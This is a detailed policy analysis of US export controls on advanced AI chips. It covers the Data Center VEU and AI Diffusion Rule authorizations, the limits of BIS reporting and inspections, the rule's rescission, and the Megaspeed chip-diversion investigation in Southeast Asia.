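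A company from the allied group could apparently choose the national route. The preamble opens national status, "with certain limitations", to companies headquartered anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, which leaves the United States and its allies eligible. The fleet percentages applied only to universal holders, so the company with 20,000 chips could have applied for a national authorization in Brazil and, on paper, installed up to 40,000 there in early 2025 instead of the 1,400 allowed under a universal authorization.

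A national authorization allowed a company more chips in a single country than a universal one did, unless the company's fleet was enormous. In the first quarter of 2025, the universal limit of 7 percent of a company's fleet exceeded the national ceiling of 40,000 H100s only if the company owned more than about 570,000. That threshold would have risen to 1.4 million by the end of the year and about 4.6 million in 2027. A company with 1,000,000 chips, limited to 70,000 per country under a universal authorization, would have been allowed more under a national one from the third quarter of 2025.

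The advantage of universal status was convenience. The company with 1,000,000 chips could have opened sites in ten countries with one approval, without listing its customers or negotiating conditions for each site. Under the national route, it would have filed ten applications, named its customers in each and perhaps waited for ten governments to give assurances. It could not have combined the two routes to avoid the percentage limits, because those counted everything the corporate group owned. A smaller company that wanted one large foreign data center would have gained more from the national route's higher ceiling than from this convenience.

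Companies headquartered in the allied group could also apply for an ordinary license. One paragraph of the regulations gave these companies a presumption of approval for any shipment, while the next applied the country allocation to shipments to countries outside the group. Both paragraphs covered a US company building a data center in Brazil. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the allocation as applying to buyers headquartered outside the group, so the US company might have kept receiving licenses after Brazilian buyers had used up the allocation.

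### The security baseline

Applicants for universal and national authorizations had to commit to the same guidelines, published in a new supplement to the regulations. The guidelines first required a company to have a history of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards in a large data center, or a credible plan for meeting them. The same applied to complying with US export law and respecting human rights, so a new company could qualify on its plans alone.

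The next guideline barred ties, including joint research, with foreign military and military-intelligence organizations as the EAR define them. It covered the company's parents and subsidiaries and their staff in their professional roles. For a large conglomerate, this would have meant examining businesses unrelated to the data center.

The guidelines on Chinese technology and money were the most detailed. An applicant had to:

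- follow the US rules on investing in sensitive Chinese technology as if it were a US person, even if it was not
- eliminate any dependence on advanced chips and advanced networking equipment made by companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country
- eliminate any dependence on equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission lists as security risks
- notify the US government of joint ventures and other cooperation with companies from those countries, or with parties on the Entity List or the Treasury Department's main sanctions list
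- report ownership stakes and debts held by such parties, except for investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower

This was narrower than the 2024 regulations, which on a literal reading excluded all Chinese-made equipment from the building. An ordinary Chinese power supply would no longer have counted against an applicant, though a Chinese network switch of the listed types would have. The new rule placed stricter requirements on the owner. Its investment rules applied to the whole corporate group, so an Emirati fund with a data-center business might have had to change how it invested in China to buy American chips. Even small shareholdings could have required reporting, because the exception ended at a stake of 0.1 percent in a company worth $1 billion.

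The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before publication, and BIS intended to count chips toward the allocations from that date. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the changes until May 15, after the first-quarter ceiling had expired. Shipments already in transit on May 15 could be completed under the old terms until June 16.

Three of the guidelines had a later deadline, January 15, 2026. BIS also used these three as the security standard for buildings where allied companies wanted to store the weights of the most advanced AI models outside Macau and the D:5 countries. An owner had to certify in its application that it would meet the three guidelines by the deadline, so it could have received chips for eight months after the main compliance date before all the required protections had to be in place.

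### From non-enforcement to removal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department's BIS announced that it would publish a notice rescinding the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS said it would tell its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and would issue a replacement "in the future". Chipmakers and many of the countries outside the allied group had objected to the rule.

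ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported this as a rescission, but the announcement alone did not change the Code of Federal Regulations. The worldwide license requirement, the authorizations, the ceilings and the purchase-order duty all stayed in the text.

The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to determine whether the press release was a rule. The question mattered because federal law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The GAO addressed her request in a formal decision more than six months after the press release.

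Non-enforcement also made it harder to tell which of the older controls still applied. Since November 2023, overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other D:5 countries had needed a license for advanced AI chips, even in countries where other buyers did not. The AI Diffusion Rule removed the most powerful chips from the paragraph that imposed this requirement, because the new worldwide requirement would cover them. When BIS said it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, a reader of the regulations could reasonably wonder whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a license for H100s.

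BIS did not answer that question until May 31, 2026, more than a year later. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that new guidance confirmed the 2023 requirement had continued to apply and responded to industry confusion after the May 2025 announcement. The rewritten paragraph probably caused much of that confusion.

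The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. It released the replacement on November 15, according to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives November 19 as the date of publication and legal effect, so the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after Commerce had abandoned it. The new rule restored the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added a control on remote access by customers from D:5 countries and Macau. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed the worldwide licensing framework, and the data-center program was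 removed with it.

BIS appears never to have listed a data center under any of the three authorizations. The public list of approved buyers had no data center on it in October 2024, and no data center is publicly known to have been added since. The original program had little time to approve anyone before BIS split it, because an application might have to wait for a foreign government's assurances. The universal and national authorizations were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which "has never been enforced", according to the replacement rule as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

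That statement does not rule out that companies applied or that BIS approved some of them. Under the January 2025 rule, an approved owner could show suppliers its letter from BIS and start receiving chips before BIS added its address to the public list. BIS could therefore have approved a company in the first months of 2025 without leaving a public trace. After May 13, companies had much less reason to seek approval. In Brazil or India, their suppliers no longer faced a license requirement that BIS meant to enforce. In the Gulf, where the 2023 requirement still applied, suppliers could keep applying for individual licenses.

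## What an authorization let the government see after the chips arrived

The holder of a data-center authorization had to report to BIS twice a year and open its records and sites to US officials. No data center is publicly known to have held one, so there are no reports or inspections to judge. But the rules specify what BIS would have received, and BIS had used record reviews, visits and revocation in its older program for factories since 2007.

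### The six-monthly report

Under the 2024 rule in the Federal Register, a holder reported by July 15 on the first half of the year and by January 15 on the second half. Suppose the Abu Dhabi company from the earlier example has received its 8,000 H100s and rents them to the banks, the hospital group and the carmaker. Its staff would write every part of the report, and BIS could check each part against other evidence:

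| Part of the report | What it would show | What BIS could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Current inventory of items received | How many chips the company still has | Suppliers' reports, US export filings, a count on site |
| Dates of receipt, and who received the items | When the chips arrived and who took delivery | Shipping notices, suppliers' records |
| Description of how the computing power is being used | The rough split between kinds of work | The plan in the application, logs on site |
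| Current customers, with a description of their use | Who rents the chips, and for what | Contracts, bills, the customers themselves |

BIS could check the hardware figures best because other companies reported on the same chips. Every six months, the Singapore distributor had to report the buyer's name and address and the quantity, value and classification of what it delivered. For chips shipped directly from the United States, BIS could use export filings. If suppliers reported 8,000 chips and the company listed 7,400, BIS would know to ask about the other 600.

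However, the inventory might not have covered every chip in the building. Under the rule, it had to list "eligible items received", which a holder could take to mean only the chips received under the authorization. A company that had also bought chips under ordinary licenses could have run them in the same cluster and left them out of the inventory.

The requirements for reporting how the chips were used were much looser. BIS set no units and no template, and it asked holders to mail the report to an office in Washington. An entry such as "medical imaging, about a fifth of capacity" might have been enough. Each approval was to specify what the reports must contain, so BIS could have demanded more from a particular company. An approval that required chip-hours for each customer would have made the reports far more useful.

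The word "current" also gives holders an argument for leaving out former customers. If a customer rented half the chips from February to April and then left, the July report had to cover those months, but the holder could argue that the customer did not belong on a list of current customers. Even a complete report could leave BIS unaware of work done in early January until the middle of July, six and a half months later.

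### What the AI Diffusion Rule added

The January 2025 rule kept the January and July reports and added a broader count of chips. Guidelines from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required each holder to account for its chips every February 1 and August 1, facility by facility, for itself and all its parents and subsidiaries. The count covered purchases and transfers, chips that had arrived but were not yet running, and chips lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale. It would have largely closed the gap in reporting on separately licensed chips. BIS also needed totals for whole corporate groups to apply the percentage limits on universal holders.

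One line of the requirement appears to contain a drafting error. It requires reporting on the chips installed in data centers everywhere except Macau, the D:5 countries and "countries not listed" in the allied group. Read literally, it covers only the allies, although the limits on chip numbers mainly concerned other countries. BIS presumably meant to include countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Brazil.

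The new count did not cover customers, so any regular list of them had to come from the older report. But BIS also set specific limits on use, which gave inspectors definite violations to look for. Without permission, a holder could not train a model using 10^26 or more computing operations at a site outside the allied group. Nor could it rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside the group. It could further train, or fine-tune, an existing model of that size if this took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. Holders could still rent out chips to run finished models without restriction.

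An inspector would have struggled to apply the 25 percent limit. The holder might know how many operations a customer's fine-tuning took, but it would need the total for the model's original training from the developer, which might be a different company and might not publish the number.

Holders also had to log how their systems were used, keep records for five years and tell BIS whenever they failed to meet a requirement. Between reports, a holder had to notify BIS of theft, loss or tampering during shipment within 30 days. A universal holder also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another, and BIS could then require a license for the move.

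The guidelines added one regular outside check. Every year, an assessor recognized by the government for FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal agencies, had to attest that the data center met a demanding set of US government security standards. BIS would have learned a good deal from this attestation about locks, guards, software and protection against intruders. It did not cover the customer list or the limits on training, so an owner could pass while misreporting its own work.

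BIS postponed the guidelines on usage logs and outside attestation until January 2026, so for the first eight months a holder did not have to keep the logs that an inspector would most want to read.

### Owners that rent out chips and owners that use them

For an owner that rents out its chips, the authorization partly served the purpose of a know-your-customer rule. The Abu Dhabi company would name the carmaker to BIS and describe how the carmaker used the chips. An inspector could compare that description with the contract and the bills, and the carmaker would have its own records. BIS would also have received this customer list routinely, whereas under Commerce's January 2024 proposal for cloud companies it would have received most customer records only on request.

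The list would have been only as reliable as the company's knowledge of its customers. Suppose one tenant is a small software firm in Dubai that resells its computing time to a laboratory in Shenzhen. The company could truthfully report the Dubai firm without mentioning the laboratory, because the 2024 rule set no minimum standard for finding out who ultimately used a customer's computing time.

BIS would have had one advantage over any single cloud company because it received all the reports. A customer that rents 3,000 chips from each of three owners may look unremarkable to each of them. Egan and Heim saw antitrust law as an obstacle to cloud companies sharing such information, but it would not have stopped BIS from combining the three reports. To do so, BIS would have needed all three owners to hold authorizations, use the same name for the customer and describe its use in comparable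 terms.

If the same 8,000 chips belonged to a laboratory that trains its own models, it would have no customers to list, and its staff would be describing their own work. If they reported a modest Arabic-language model while training something different for a foreign army, no outside company would have a bill or an account record that contradicted them. An inspector could ask for the logs, but the laboratory's staff would produce and store those too. BIS would have had to rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as published models, former employees or intelligence. A large cloud company that trains models on its own chips presents the same difficulty.

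The comparison with a cloud provider depends on what kind of owner files the report. The cloud-provider column below is based on Heim and colleagues' account of what compute providers can probably tell about their customers.

| Question | Cloud provider, about its customers | BIS, from an owner that rents out chips | BIS, from an owner that uses its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is using the chips? | The account holder and the source of payment | The customers the owner lists | The owner |
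| How much computing power do they use? | Chip-hours, as they accumulate | The owner's description, within the limit set by its inventory | The same |
| Are they training a model or running one? | Probably, from technical data | If the owner reports it | If the owner reports it |
| What is the model, and what data went into it? | Usually not, without access to the customer's code and data | Only what the customer told the owner | Whatever the owner chooses to disclose |
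| When does the answer arrive? | While the work is under way | Up to six and a half months later | The same |

Without a reporting rule, the provider may also see a large training run as it happens and have no duty to tell the government or anyone else. The owner's report would have come later and with less detail, but the government would at least have received it.

### What the chip count could rule out

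The number of chips was the most reliable figure in the reports, and it limits how large a model an owner can train. Assume that a training run achieves 40 percent of the H100's 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision:

operations = number of chips × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × seconds

Running 8,000 chips for half a year would yield about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold in the January 2025 rule. The Abu Dhabi company would need all its chips for about a year to reach the threshold of 10^26. An inspector who trusted the inventory could therefore be fairly confident that no customer had trained a model using that much computation there since the last report, whatever the company wrote about how the chips were used.

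That confidence doesn't extend to larger owners. With 40,000 chips, the national ceiling in early 2025, the same training run takes about 73 days. With 100,000, the ceiling at the end of that year, it takes about 29 days, and with the 320,000 allowed in 2027 it takes nine. At 8-bit precision, an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second, which would halve these times. A large owner could start and finish a forbidden training run between two reports. The inventory would show that the owner had enough chips for the run, but BIS could learn whether the run had taken place only from the owner's own description or from an inspection.

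BIS could therefore learn something from a six-monthly report about who had access to the chips and how much they could have computed, but not reliably who had trained which models. To establish that, it would have needed to examine logs and contracts on site, and its experience with the factory program suggests that this would have been difficult.

### On-site reviews in the factory program

BIS created the original validated end-user program in June 2007 and approved the first five companies, all in China, that October. Three of them could receive equipment or materials for making semiconductors. Commerce planned to review each company's file every six months, using the company's reports, public data, intelligence and information from the department's enforcement staff. After the first shipment, it would also conduct a second six-monthly review that added export filings and suppliers' data.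 The committee that approved the companies could then decide whether a visit was necessary.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that the visits were the weak part of this plan. Commerce had called them critical, and every approved company had agreed to admit US officials. But in October 2007, China's commerce ministry barred Chinese companies from hosting foreign governments for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission, so a company's agreement was not enough on its own to secure a visit.

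Commerce tried to use a 2004 agreement with China on checks of licensed goods while it negotiated a new one. The 2004 agreement required an end-user statement from the Chinese ministry, which the new program's rules did not require. In April 2008, Commerce asked the five companies to obtain these statements anyway. One company said some of its suppliers kept using their existing licenses to avoid the extra work. Commerce asked to make one visit under the 2004 agreement, and the two governments agreed to postpone it.

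Commerce also had not settled how to conduct a visit. Ten months after starting the program, it circulated draft rules for choosing which companies to inspect, but the other departments had not agreed to them by September 2008. The US export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for the reviews. GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program in China until it had an agreement and procedures. Commerce replied that the 2004 agreement covered all export-control inspections in China and that its general procedures for checks would be enough. GAO disagreed, partly because those procedures were for checking whether a particular item was being used as its license required, while reviews of approved companies were supposed to be broader.

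The committee approved the first five companies without visiting them, because its members already knew them from years of license applications. That familiarity may have made the members overconfident. Export Law Blog's *Two of Five BIS Validated End Users Linked to Chinese Military* (2008) reported that two of the five apparently had military ties, which led a US lawmaker to ask how they had been approved. Critics wanted Commerce to examine each applicant's associated companies as well as the applicant. The January 2025 guidelines did this for data centers by extending the bar on military ties to parents and subsidiaries.

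In December 2008, a Commerce official told The Washington Times (2008) that the department would fix the program or end it before the Bush administration left office in January. BIS disputed the newspaper's account. BIS said it had been able to check sites in China and was trying to formalize procedures for future visits, but conceded that it might suspend the program if that failed (Burns 2008). The program survived, and BIS continued to add companies. India offers little further evidence, since the list BIS reprinted in 2024 had only one Indian entry, for a GE subsidiary.

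The dispute with China is an imperfect guide to the Gulf. A government that wants American chips has a reason to let inspectors in, and BIS intended to seek assurances from host governments before approving data centers. The January 2025 guidelines also tied national status to an arrangement between the United States and the host government, so BIS could have settled access to sites before any chips arrived. In 2007, it had approved the companies before negotiating access.

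Data centers are also harder to inspect than chip factories because the same hardware can do many kinds of work. A machine for etching silicon wafers does only one, so an inspector who finds it in the right factory learns something about its use. A rack of H100s looks the same whether it is analyzing medical scans or training a model for a weapons laboratory. An inspector could confirm the inventory by counting the chips, but checking their use would require someone who could read the logs and recognize when they were incomplete.

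### How many inspectors BIS has

BIS checks foreign buyers before it approves a license (pre-license checks) and after delivery (post-shipment verifications), and calls both "end-use checks". BIS had 11 export control officers abroad and had conducted checks in 60 countries, according to the findings of a 2025 bill as summarized by congress.wiki (2025). The bill would place at least 20 officers at US embassies and consulates over five years. BIS has asked for a larger increase, 40 additional officers, in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*.

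People other than the 11 officers can also visit a site. In 2008, GAO noted that special agents and other US government staff carried out checks too. BIS as a whole has grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in fiscal year 2024, according to a later GAO review, but many of those employees review licenses or investigate cases in the United States.

Even so, BIS checks only a small share of shipments. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General reported in June 2026 that export control officers verified less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG 2026). The share for AI data centers could have been higher, since BIS can concentrate on sensitive goods and large buyers. If all ten applicants it expected in 2024 had operated two sites each, visiting every site annually would have taken 20 trips a year. Universal authorizations would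 have made annual visits much harder, because one holder could open data centers in many countries under a single approval.

BIS's methods may have been a bigger constraint than its numbers. A May 2026 audit by Commerce OIG (2026) found that BIS had neither documented its process for end-use checks nor written detailed procedures for them. Inspectors did not send their supervisors evidence from some visits. Staff did not always open an investigative lead after a check went badly, or complete the required enforcement steps when they could not verify a buyer. The audit covered controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, before the data-center program existed. But the lack of written procedures closely resembles what GAO found in Beijing in 2008, and data centers would have required more specialized inspections than either audit considered.

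### What revocation could do

BIS could respond to a bad report or a failed inspection by revoking the authorization. The January 2025 guidelines also let BIS act if either government ended its arrangement with the other. BIS could then revoke the national authorizations that depended on the arrangement and stop universal holders from operating in that country.

The factory program is a recent example of revocation. In October 2022, when BIS restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, it gave the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK hynix a waiver for their Chinese factories. BIS extended the waiver in 2023 by widening the companies' entries on the list of approved buyers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025). BIS said then that it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting supply chains. The new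 entries covered almost everything subject to the EAR, but not equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits, or that equipment's parts, software and technology.

On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would remove both companies' factories from the list, along with a plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought from Intel earlier that year. BIS called the program a "loophole" because it let certain foreign firms send chipmaking equipment and technology to China without a specific license (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities*, 2025). The approval committee had decided on the removals, which took effect on December 31 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). After that, the factories' suppliers and parent companies faced license requirements (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned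 Chip Factories in China*).

BIS's stated objection was to the arrangement itself and would have applied however well the chipmakers had complied. An authorization is therefore less valuable to a data-center owner as a reward for compliance. An owner might disclose its customers, refit its building and admit inspectors for two years, then lose its approval because a new administration disliked the program. BIS gave the chipmakers about four months to prepare, but the 2024 data-center rule promised no notice period.

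The threat of revocation probably also gives BIS less power over a data center than over a chip factory, which needs a steady supply of parts, materials and service to keep producing. A data center needs replacement parts too, but its owner can run the chips it already has for years. Losing the authorization would worry an owner that planned to buy the next generation of chips much more than one that had already bought everything it needed.

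The 2024 rule did not require an owner to return its chips or switch them off after losing its authorization. It required reports from companies that "make use of" the program, but did not specify whether a former holder had to keep sending them. If that duty ended with the authorization, BIS would have stopped further shipments but also stopped receiving regular reports on the chips already in the data center.

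## Which chips sold outright the authorizations could reach

Owners had a reason to accept these reports and inspections only if their suppliers otherwise needed a license for each sale. How many owners the authorizations could reach therefore depended on where BIS required a license, which changed greatly between October 2024 and January 2025.

### How the license requirement set the limits

Under the 2024 Federal Register rule, an owner could use a Data Center VEU authorization only if its chips would otherwise have needed a license for the destination.

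Suppose the Abu Dhabi company from the earlier example were in Johor, Malaysia, with the same plan to buy 8,000 H100s. In 2024, its suppliers could have shipped all four orders without asking BIS, as long as neither the company nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another D:5 country and no end-use control applied. The company couldn't have obtained a Data Center VEU, even to reassure its customers. BIS would have received no customer list, security plan or six-monthly report. The same was true of buyers in Singapore and Indonesia.

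The AI Diffusion Rule would have changed this by requiring a license everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the requirement would provide "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. The Johor company's first order, for 2,000 H100s, would have exceeded the yearly limit for the small-purchase exception, so its suppliers would have needed a license. That would have given the company a reason to seek a national authorization.

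The 2025 rule also changed which foreign-made chips US law covered. Nvidia has its most advanced chips made in Taiwan. US jurisdiction over such chips can rest on a "foreign direct product" rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology. In 2024, the AI version of this rule applied to chips going to the country groups that already needed a license. BIS replaced that list of groups with the word "worldwide". Before this change, a chip sent directly from Taiwan to Malaysia might have fallen outside US export law, unless it was subject to that law on other grounds.

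In March 2026, after the Justice Department indicted three people over diverted chips, senators asked the Commerce Secretary to consider pausing all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Their letter named Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Of those four countries, BIS was then enforcing a license requirement by destination only for Vietnam. Suppliers to the other three generally had no license for BIS to pause, except for sales to companies with a Chinese parent.

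### The two regimes, case by case

The table applies both sets of rules to the main kinds of owner and sale. Each cell gives the license requirement, then whether an authorization was available, then the oversight that followed. "Elsewhere" means outside the United States, the allied group, Macau and Country Group D:5. The right-hand column describes the AI Diffusion Rule as written, although BIS never enforced it.

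| Case | Data Center VEU, October 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner on US soil | No license; no authorization; no reports | No license; no authorization needed; US chips reported only by holders of a universal authorization |
| Owner in an allied country | No license; no authorization; ordinary export rules | License, with an exception if owner and ultimate parent were both from the group; authorization available; one-time certification, sent to BIS for large buyers |
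| Small buyer elsewhere | License only in some countries, such as Saudi Arabia; authorization available there; license conditions or six-monthly reports | Exception from the license; authorization available; statement of purchases, with a copy to BIS |
| Large buyer in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam | License; authorization available; license conditions, or reports and inspections | License within the country's allocation; authorization available; license conditions, or reports, inspections and limits on training |
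| Large buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia | No license; no authorization; no routine oversight | The same as for Saudi Arabia |
| Company with a Chinese parent, operating abroad | License, presumed denied; authorization possible on paper in some countries; review before any sale | License, presumed denied; authorization unlikely; review before any sale |
| Chips resold within a country | License only in some countries; no authorization for a new owner; otherwise ordinary export rules | License everywhere outside the United States, with exceptions; authorization available to the new owner; BIS could review the new owner |
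| Chips installed before the rule | No new license; no authorization needed to keep them; no new reports | The same, except that universal holders had to count them |
| Diverted chips | License needed to send them to China, presumed denied; no authorization; investigation afterwards | The same, but an unlicensed resale on the way would also be a violation in more countries |

Neither regime required a license for a chip sold and used inside the United States, even if the buyer was foreign. The 2025 rule would have affected a US owner only if the owner wanted to build abroad or export the weights of a very large closed model. BIS could have examined the recipient of the exported weights, but buying the chips and training the model would not have required a license.

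BIS's explanation was unclear about data centers in allied countries owned by companies from outside the group, such as an Emirati company's site in Germany. In one passage, BIS presumed approval of license applications to supply any buyer located in an allied country. In another, it placed buyers headquartered outside the group under the country allocations, although it set no allocation for Germany. The company could have avoided the question by seeking a national authorization.

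Small buyers elsewhere would have left more of a record in 2025 than in 2024, even without a license. The supplier had a copy of the purchase statement, and the buyer had to notify BIS once it reached the yearly limit. BIS could have noticed a fast-growing company in Indonesia, but would not have known who the company's customers were.

### Chinese parents and resales

In 2024, the only buyers in Malaysia or Singapore whose suppliers already needed a license were companies with a Chinese parent. These companies apparently could not have obtained a Data Center VEU there, because BIS had limited the program to destinations that required a license, and their suppliers needed one because of the buyer's parent company rather than its location.

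The 2025 wording was probably looser than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended. It opened national status to companies if either they or their ultimate parent were headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries. A Malaysian-headquartered subsidiary of a Chinese company would meet that test. But BIS would still have presumed denial of a license for that subsidiary, so an authorization was unlikely.

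An older exception, Notified Advanced Computing, let suppliers send some less sensitive chips to Chinese-owned companies after notifying BIS. It did not cover the most powerful chips designed or marketed for data centers. In January 2025, BIS added questions to the notice about whether the buyer would combine the chips into a cluster, how powerful the cluster would be, and whether outside customers would use it through the cloud. BIS therefore planned to ask about cloud use even for weaker chips and for buyers without an authorization.

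The two regimes differed most on resales. The small-purchase exception did not apply to transfers within a country, so a Malaysian company selling even one server of H100s to another Malaysian company would normally have needed a license. The main relief was a separate supply-chain exception, which allowed private companies to receive chips for development, manufacturing or storage, but not for training AI models. These companies had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving each facility and update the records at least every six months.

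A criminal case in Singapore shows how large resales can be. Prosecutors say two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, bought 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware from a third company, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by Aperia. The charges are under Singapore law and do not establish that anyone broke US export rules.

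If the servers were transferred inside Singapore between companies without Chinese parent companies, the sales needed no license based on destination under the 2024 map. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the seller would have needed a license unless an exception applied or the buyer held an authorization. But the last of the 41 transactions took place three months before companies had to comply with those requirements.

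### Chips already in place

Both regimes applied mainly to new shipments. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an owner that had installed 10,000 chips in Malaysia by the end of 2024 could keep running them without applying for a license or authorization, though a later sale of those chips could require a license.

If a chip owner later sought an authorization, the chips it already had could affect how many more it was allowed to buy. A universal holder had to include every advanced AI chip it owned when calculating its percentage limits. It was less clear whether national holders had to count older chips. BIS described their ceilings as limits on the installed base, which suggests that older chips would count, but elsewhere it indicated that it would count shipments from the day the rule took effect. Under the 40,000-chip ceiling for early 2025, a company that already had 30,000 H100s in one country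 could have added 10,000 more if older chips counted and 40,000 if they didn't.

Authorizations had even less direct effect on chips that someone had already diverted. Sending them to China without permission was illegal under both regimes, and BIS would have had to find them through an investigation. An earlier inventory from an authorized owner might have shown when the chips disappeared. The worldwide license requirement could also have made an unlicensed resale in Singapore or Malaysia a violation before the chips reached China.

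Other governments decide for themselves whether to act on such a violation. Singapore does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally, according to HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, although it prosecutes fraud and other breaches of its own laws. Malaysia began requiring its own permits for exports and transshipments of advanced US AI chips in July 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported.

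### Megaspeed in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware described it as Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. It operated outside the major cloud companies, in countries where the 2024 program was not available, so it is a useful test of both regimes.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. The following month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company on site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. The two departments described these events in a November 2026 statement, as reported in Mint's *US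 began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. They had announced no charges.

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred.

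Megaspeed faces two separate allegations about its chips. One is that customers in China used them remotely. The New York Times reported in October 2025, as summarized by Cherney of Reuters, that chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve such customers. The other is that Megaspeed diverted the chips themselves. In a letter, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called the case one of "diversion of American advanced chips to China" and asked who was helping to avoid US controls.

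The difference matters because the United States allowed many such rentals for years. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had such an arrangement with Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysian authorities have been examining whether its local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, sent imported chips on to other countries. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country.

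Under the 2024 rules, whether the authorizations could reach Megaspeed's chips depended first on who owned the company. HeadTopics reports that company filings show it as wholly owned by Swiftdata, another company registered in Singapore. If Swiftdata was the ultimate parent and had its headquarters there, Megaspeed's suppliers did not need a destination-based license to sell it chips for Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Megaspeed could not have obtained a Data Center VEU, and it did not have to give BIS a customer list.

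If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, however, the suppliers would have needed a license for every shipment of these chips from November 2023 on. Senator Cotton's letter called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which it described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware described Megaspeed's predecessor as a Chinese gaming company with state ties. Neither description proves that Megaspeed still had a Chinese parent when it bought the chips. To apply for an authorization, Megaspeed would have had to disclose its ownership, whereas a supplier that needed no license had to rely on its own checks.

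If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, Megaspeed would have needed a separate national authorization for each country where it wanted to build, unless it stayed within the small-purchase exception or its suppliers obtained licenses. It would have had to name its customers, which Hindustan Times reports included Alibaba. The newspaper also reports that Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, provided Megaspeed with millions of dollars in capital. Megaspeed might have had to report that financing under the rule's guidelines on Chinese investment.

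An authorization would not have banned every rental to Alibaba, since the rule's limit on customers' training applied only to very large models. But BIS could have added stricter conditions or refused the authorization based on what it learned about the customer.

Because Apex has a Chinese parent, it already needed a license to receive advanced AI chips in Singapore, and BIS presumed denial. But it could rent computing power there from another owner. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* cites The Wall Street Journal as reporting that Apex procured computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba. BIS put Apex on the Entity List in November 2026, which changed little for direct purchases of these chips because of the existing license requirement. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

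The AI Diffusion Rule would probably have taken effect too late to cover many of Megaspeed's purchases. The company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to filings reported by HeadTopics. Suppliers did not have to comply with the worldwide license requirement until May 15, 2025, a few weeks before Nvidia stopped selling to the company. To require an authorization before Megaspeed expanded, BIS would have had to impose the license requirement in Southeast Asia at least a year earlier.

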